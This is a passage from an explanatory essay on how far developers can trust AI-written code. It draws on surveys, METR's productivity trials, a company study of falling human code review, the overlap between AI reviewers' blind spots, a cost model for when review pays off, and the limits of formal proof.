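| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

A developer who is wary of AI code and reads every line of it would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 she could choose the top answer in the table and count as trusting, without having changed her mind. The two surveys therefore can't show how much trust has grown. The 2026 question is more useful because it asks when people trust the output. Nearly half said they do when they can check it.

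Their habits roughly fit that answer. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems. Caution may explain the lower figure, but many developers rarely work on production systems, and some employers forbid AI tools there. The respondents are also not a random sample, because, as Our World in Data points out, people who often visit Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

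Checking code is also harder than it sounds. In 2025 the most common frustration was AI output that was almost right, chosen by 66% of respondents, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report on the results, 60% of those with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups could be right, since beginners usually write worse code, but beginners are also the least able to notice the mistakes in code that is almost right.

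A survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, suggests that many developers don't always check AI-written code, even though they don't fully trust it. The survey had more than 1,100 respondents, according to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). It also reports that 61% said AI often produced code that looked right but was unreliable, and 38% found AI code harder to review than code written by people.

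TechTarget reported that 96% of developers "don't trust" AI-written code, but Sonar's figure was for developers who don't fully trust it. That includes someone who is 99% sure a function is correct as well as someone who expects it to fail. Always checking the code is also a strict standard, since a developer who skips one check a month doesn't meet it. Skipping a check may be sensible for a prototype, where unchecked code may do no harm. Among respondents, 88% used AI for prototypes and 58% used it for mission-critical services, so Sonar would have had to ask which code went unchecked to tell whether their trust was well calibrated. Sonar also benefits when people worry about unchecked code, and it recruited some of the respondents from its own community.

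### Misjudging one's own speed

Developers can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

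METR's confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The slowdown may have been slight, but a 20% saving is far outside that range. The trial measured time, not faults, so it doesn't show that developers misjudge whether code is correct. They may be better at judging correctness, because a failed test is easier to notice than a few lost minutes.

A larger trial began in August 2025 with newer tools but had problems. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the original trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warns against posts that present the 18% as an established gain.

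METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps, because some developers refused to work without AI and others withheld tasks they expected it to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of 100 minutes each, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If she withholds the five that AI would speed up, METR will measure no effect, although AI would have saved her 250 minutes out of 1,000. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

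METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The refusals show how heavily these developers rely on AI, but not whether that reliance is justified.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a company's records rather than people's own accounts. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

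The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, but AI was probably not the only cause of the increase. To allow for general trends, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI raised output by 46%. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12%, which could be due to chance. METR's original trial also used mature projects, which may partly explain why it found no gain.

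Review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to the growth in the number of pull requests.

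| Human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | The 310 that replaced them by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| None | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

The available measures of quality changed little. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have turned down more bad code, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because each one took little effort.

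A flat revert rate is weak evidence of good code, because teams tend to revert a change when it breaks something quickly and visibly. If an engineer discovers three months later that an invoice program rounds the wrong way, she will probably write a new fix instead. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the check was coarse because they did not know which files each fix touched. They had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain.

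They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and the records support this limited conclusion. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so they regard its gain as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

Google's DORA programme surveys people at many more organisations about how their teams deliver software, but in less detail. Its 2025 report linked greater use of AI to higher output but also to lower stability, meaning that more changes failed in production or needed unplanned rework. This is compatible with the flat revert rate, because a team can repair a bad change without reverting it. But METR's trial gives some reason to doubt self-reported answers like these. DORA's results are also correlations, and teams that adopt AI quickly may take more risks in general, which could cause the instability.

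### Whether people or models find the faults

People find faults that tests miss. The maintainers whom METR paid to review AI-written changes would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. It is less clear how people compare with models as reviewers. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports. The contractors had not known the code for long, unlike an engineer who has worked on one project for years.

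A change to Anthropic's Claude Code that made it drop its earlier reasoning passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic later ran its Code Review tool on the same pull requests, with all the repositories needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the fault, but Opus 4.6 did not. The fault arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of its history, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning, so a reviewer who saw only the changed lines could easily have missed it. Anthropic is now adding a way to give its review tool more repositories.

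This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, and Anthropic has not published how many times it ran each model. If both models had an even chance of finding the fault and each ran once, Opus 4.7 would succeed and Opus 4.6 would fail a quarter of the time. Anthropic also hasn't published whether Opus 4.7 could find the fault without the extra repositories, so we don't know whether the added context helped. And it tested changes it already knew were faulty, so a reviewer that objected to every change would pass. A fair comparison would also include many sound changes and count the false alarms.

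### Why a similar reviewer can miss the same faults

An agent usually corrects the mistakes it notices before it submits its code, so the faults that remain are mostly ones it could not detect. Another copy of the same model may miss them too.

Suppose the baker asks for a program that orders flour "for the week". Her shop is closed on Mondays, but the agent assumes that she bakes every day, multiplies the daily amount by seven, and writes a test that checks for that total. A second copy of the model reads the request the same way and approves both the code and the test. The baker's apprentice, who doesn't work on Mondays, would probably spot the mistake at once.

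The combined benefit of several reviews depends on how much the reviewers' blind spots overlap. If 100 faults reach a reviewer who catches 60% of them, 40 remain. A second reviewer with the same success rate would catch 24 of those if the two had unrelated blind spots, but none if their blind spots were identical. Most pairs of reviewers are somewhere in between.

The closest measurement of such overlap comes from reviews of scientific papers, not code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, with the help of 45 expert scientists. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, a human and an AI reviewer 5.1% of the time, and two AI reviewers 20.9% of the time. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised,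 but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

These figures suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. But they measure what reviewers noticed, so they don't show how often reviewers miss the same software bugs. Two reviewers can also agree because both are right. Good reviewers should agree more often about code than about scientific papers, because more of the faults in code are indisputable.

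A team can make its reviewers less alike by using a model from another developer, though companies train their models on much of the same public text. The team can also give the reviewer information that the author lacked, or have it write tests from the original request before it sees the code. Human reviewers need similar precautions, because an engineer who reads the agent's explanation before the code may adopt its assumption about Mondays and then find the code reasonable.

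### When a review is worth its cost

A careful review takes time, so it makes sense only when it saves more than it costs. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault, c the chance that the review catches it, L the loss if the fault gets through, and K the cost of the review. On average, review pays when

p × c × L > K

Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty, an engineer catches 60% of the faults, each fault that escapes costs $2,000, and reviewing a change costs $40. The expected saving per review is 0.05 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $60, which is more than the review costs. If only 1% of the changes are faulty, the expected saving falls to $12 and the review costs more than it saves. Reviews break even at a fault rate of 40 / (0.60 × 2,000), or about 3.3%.

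Further invented figures show how much depends on the kind of change and the kind of reviewer.

| Case | Fault rate | Share caught | Loss | Expected saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change, engineer reviews | 5% | 60% | $2,000 | $60 | $40 |
| More reliable agent, engineer reviews | 1% | 60% | $2,000 | $12 | $40 |
| More reliable agent, payment code, engineer reviews | 1% | 60% | $50,000 | $300 | $40 |
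| More reliable agent, AI reviews | 1% | 30% | $2,000 | $6 | $1 |

A cheap AI review can be worth its cost even if it misses most faults, which helps to explain why the company studied by He and colleagues moved so much of its review to AI. A human review of payment code is worth its cost even when the agent is very reliable. Once an engineer has passed the ordinary change, however, the chance that it is still faulty is only about 2%, so a second, independent human review would save about $25, less than it would cost.

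The rule leaves out the cost of investigating false alarms. It also leaves out what engineers learn about the code by reviewing it, which can be worth paying for even when they find no fault. An average loss can also be misleading. If 99 faults out of 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $190,100, the average is $2,000, but a small company may not survive the expensive one. It would be wise to review any change that could cause such a loss, even if the average loss doesn't justify the review.

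He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a person's approval, and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

### What happens after a model update

The fault rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Reviewers see only the faults they catch, so if they catch 60%, a true rate of 3.3% will look like 2%. A team that wants 95% confidence that its agent is below the 2% break-even rate needs about 150 reviews in a row without a fault, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.05. The average developer at the company studied by He and colleagues produced 44 pull requests in April 2026, so a developer working alone at that pace would need more than three months to collect 150. By then the model may have changed, since Anthropic released three new leading models over five months of the study period, in September, November and February.

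Each update makes the old count less informative. A new model may make fewer mistakes overall and still fail at tasks that its predecessor handled well. People may also give a better model harder work. Suppose the old model had a fault rate of 2% on easy changes and 20% on hard ones, and 10% of its changes were hard. Its overall rate was

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The new model has rates of 1% and 12%, which is better on both, but the team now gives it hard changes half the time:

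0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.5%

The team needs to review more of the new model's code, even though the new model is better at everything.

Reliability can also change when the model stays the same. People who had learned in February 2026 how far they could rely on Claude Code were using a less reliable tool by early April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some of them cancelled their subscriptions. One user welcomed Anthropic's postmortem but did not believe that the company had resolved every problem, which was reasonable because the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame.

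The outside measurements that Nolan cites are weak evidence that Claude's code got worse. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in its quality. The team tracked defects, security issues and task completion rates, but the article does not explain how the team combined them into one figure. Veracode, a company that tests code for security flaws, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks. The older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so these results suggest a weakness that existed before the complaints began, rather than a decline. OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in about 30% of the tasks.

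After an update to its agent, a team can return to reviewing every change until it has a new estimate of the fault rate, then review fewer. It should keep checking a random sample of even the low-risk changes so that it continues to learn how often the agent is wrong.

### What trust should rest on

Amazon holds that AI tools need the same safeguards as any others. After the Kiro outage, which it blamed on user error, its remedies included a conventional safeguard, mandatory peer review for access to production. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare software company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should not have so much access without peer review, whether or not they use AI.

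This is sound advice, but peer review and other ordinary safeguards can fail if agents produce more work than people can handle. In the company studied by He and colleagues, changes received less human review as their number tripled. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, expects that AI-written code may overwhelm testers, who will then turn to AI for help.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the main trouble with AI-written code will come during maintenance, which is harder than writing the code. He cites the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, in which most models broke working code in over three quarters of long maintenance tasks, and a Financial Times report that Amazon had called an engineering meeting after AI-related outages. He concedes that some of the latest systems have done better, but argues that even a few errors can be deadly in critical systems. He thinks AI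 may eventually write most code while people are still needed to repair it.

The benchmark is his best evidence, but it has no comparable figures for human developers, and the wider research is divided. He and his colleagues cite studies that found more complex code and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) after developers adopted AI, but also a controlled experiment in which developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain. Their own study covers only the ten months after the company set its target, which is too short to settle a claim about software that may run for a decade.

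A commenter under Marcus's post suggests, apparently as a joke, that in ten years nobody will debug old code because AI will rewrite it from scratch. A serious form of this idea is that better models and strong tests are enough. The most prominent example is Jarred Sumner's 2026 port of Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner's employer sells the kind of model whose abilities are in question.

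A port is an unusually favourable case for this view, because the old program can serve as a test oracle. Engineers can give both versions the same input and investigate every difference, and they can use the old version's tests to check the new one. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory-handling mistakes. A team that builds a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with. Even in a port, the comparison covers only the inputs someone tries, counts the old version's faults as correct, and does not show whether people will be able to maintain the new code.

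Others would rest trust on formal proof, which covers every input. A programmer writes the specification as a logical statement, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code satisfies it. Take the function that tells the baker how many 25-kilo sacks to buy. For k kilos, where k is at least 1, the number of sacks n must satisfy

25n ≥ k and 25(n − 1) < k

so that n sacks are enough and one fewer would not be. The faulty function that divided by 20 passed all four of its tests, but it can't satisfy this specification. For 100 kilos it returns 5 sacks, and 25 × 4 is not less than 100. An agent can write both the code and the proof, and nobody has to trust the agent, because the checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it.

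There is good evidence that machine-checked proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a program they cover. In 2011, computer scientists at the University of Utah tested C compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a chip, by feeding them random programs. They found middle-stage bugs that silently produced wrong instructions in every compiler except CompCert, whose middle stages had a machine-checked proof. They did find faults in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, including one caused by a missing limit on the size of a number in the formal description of the chip.

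A proof cannot catch mistakes in the specification. If the programmer forgets the second condition for the sacks, a function that buys one sack per kilo still meets the rest of the specification, since k sacks hold 25k kilos, which is always at least k. The checker accepts the proof, and the baker who needs 100 kilos receives 2,500. Even the full specification ignores the flour already in her storeroom. For much software, such as a program that summarises emails, nobody knows how to write a complete specification. If an agent writes both the specification and the code, it can misread the request in both, as it did with the bakery's Mondays. Someone who knows the business still has to read the specification, although it is often much shorter than the code.
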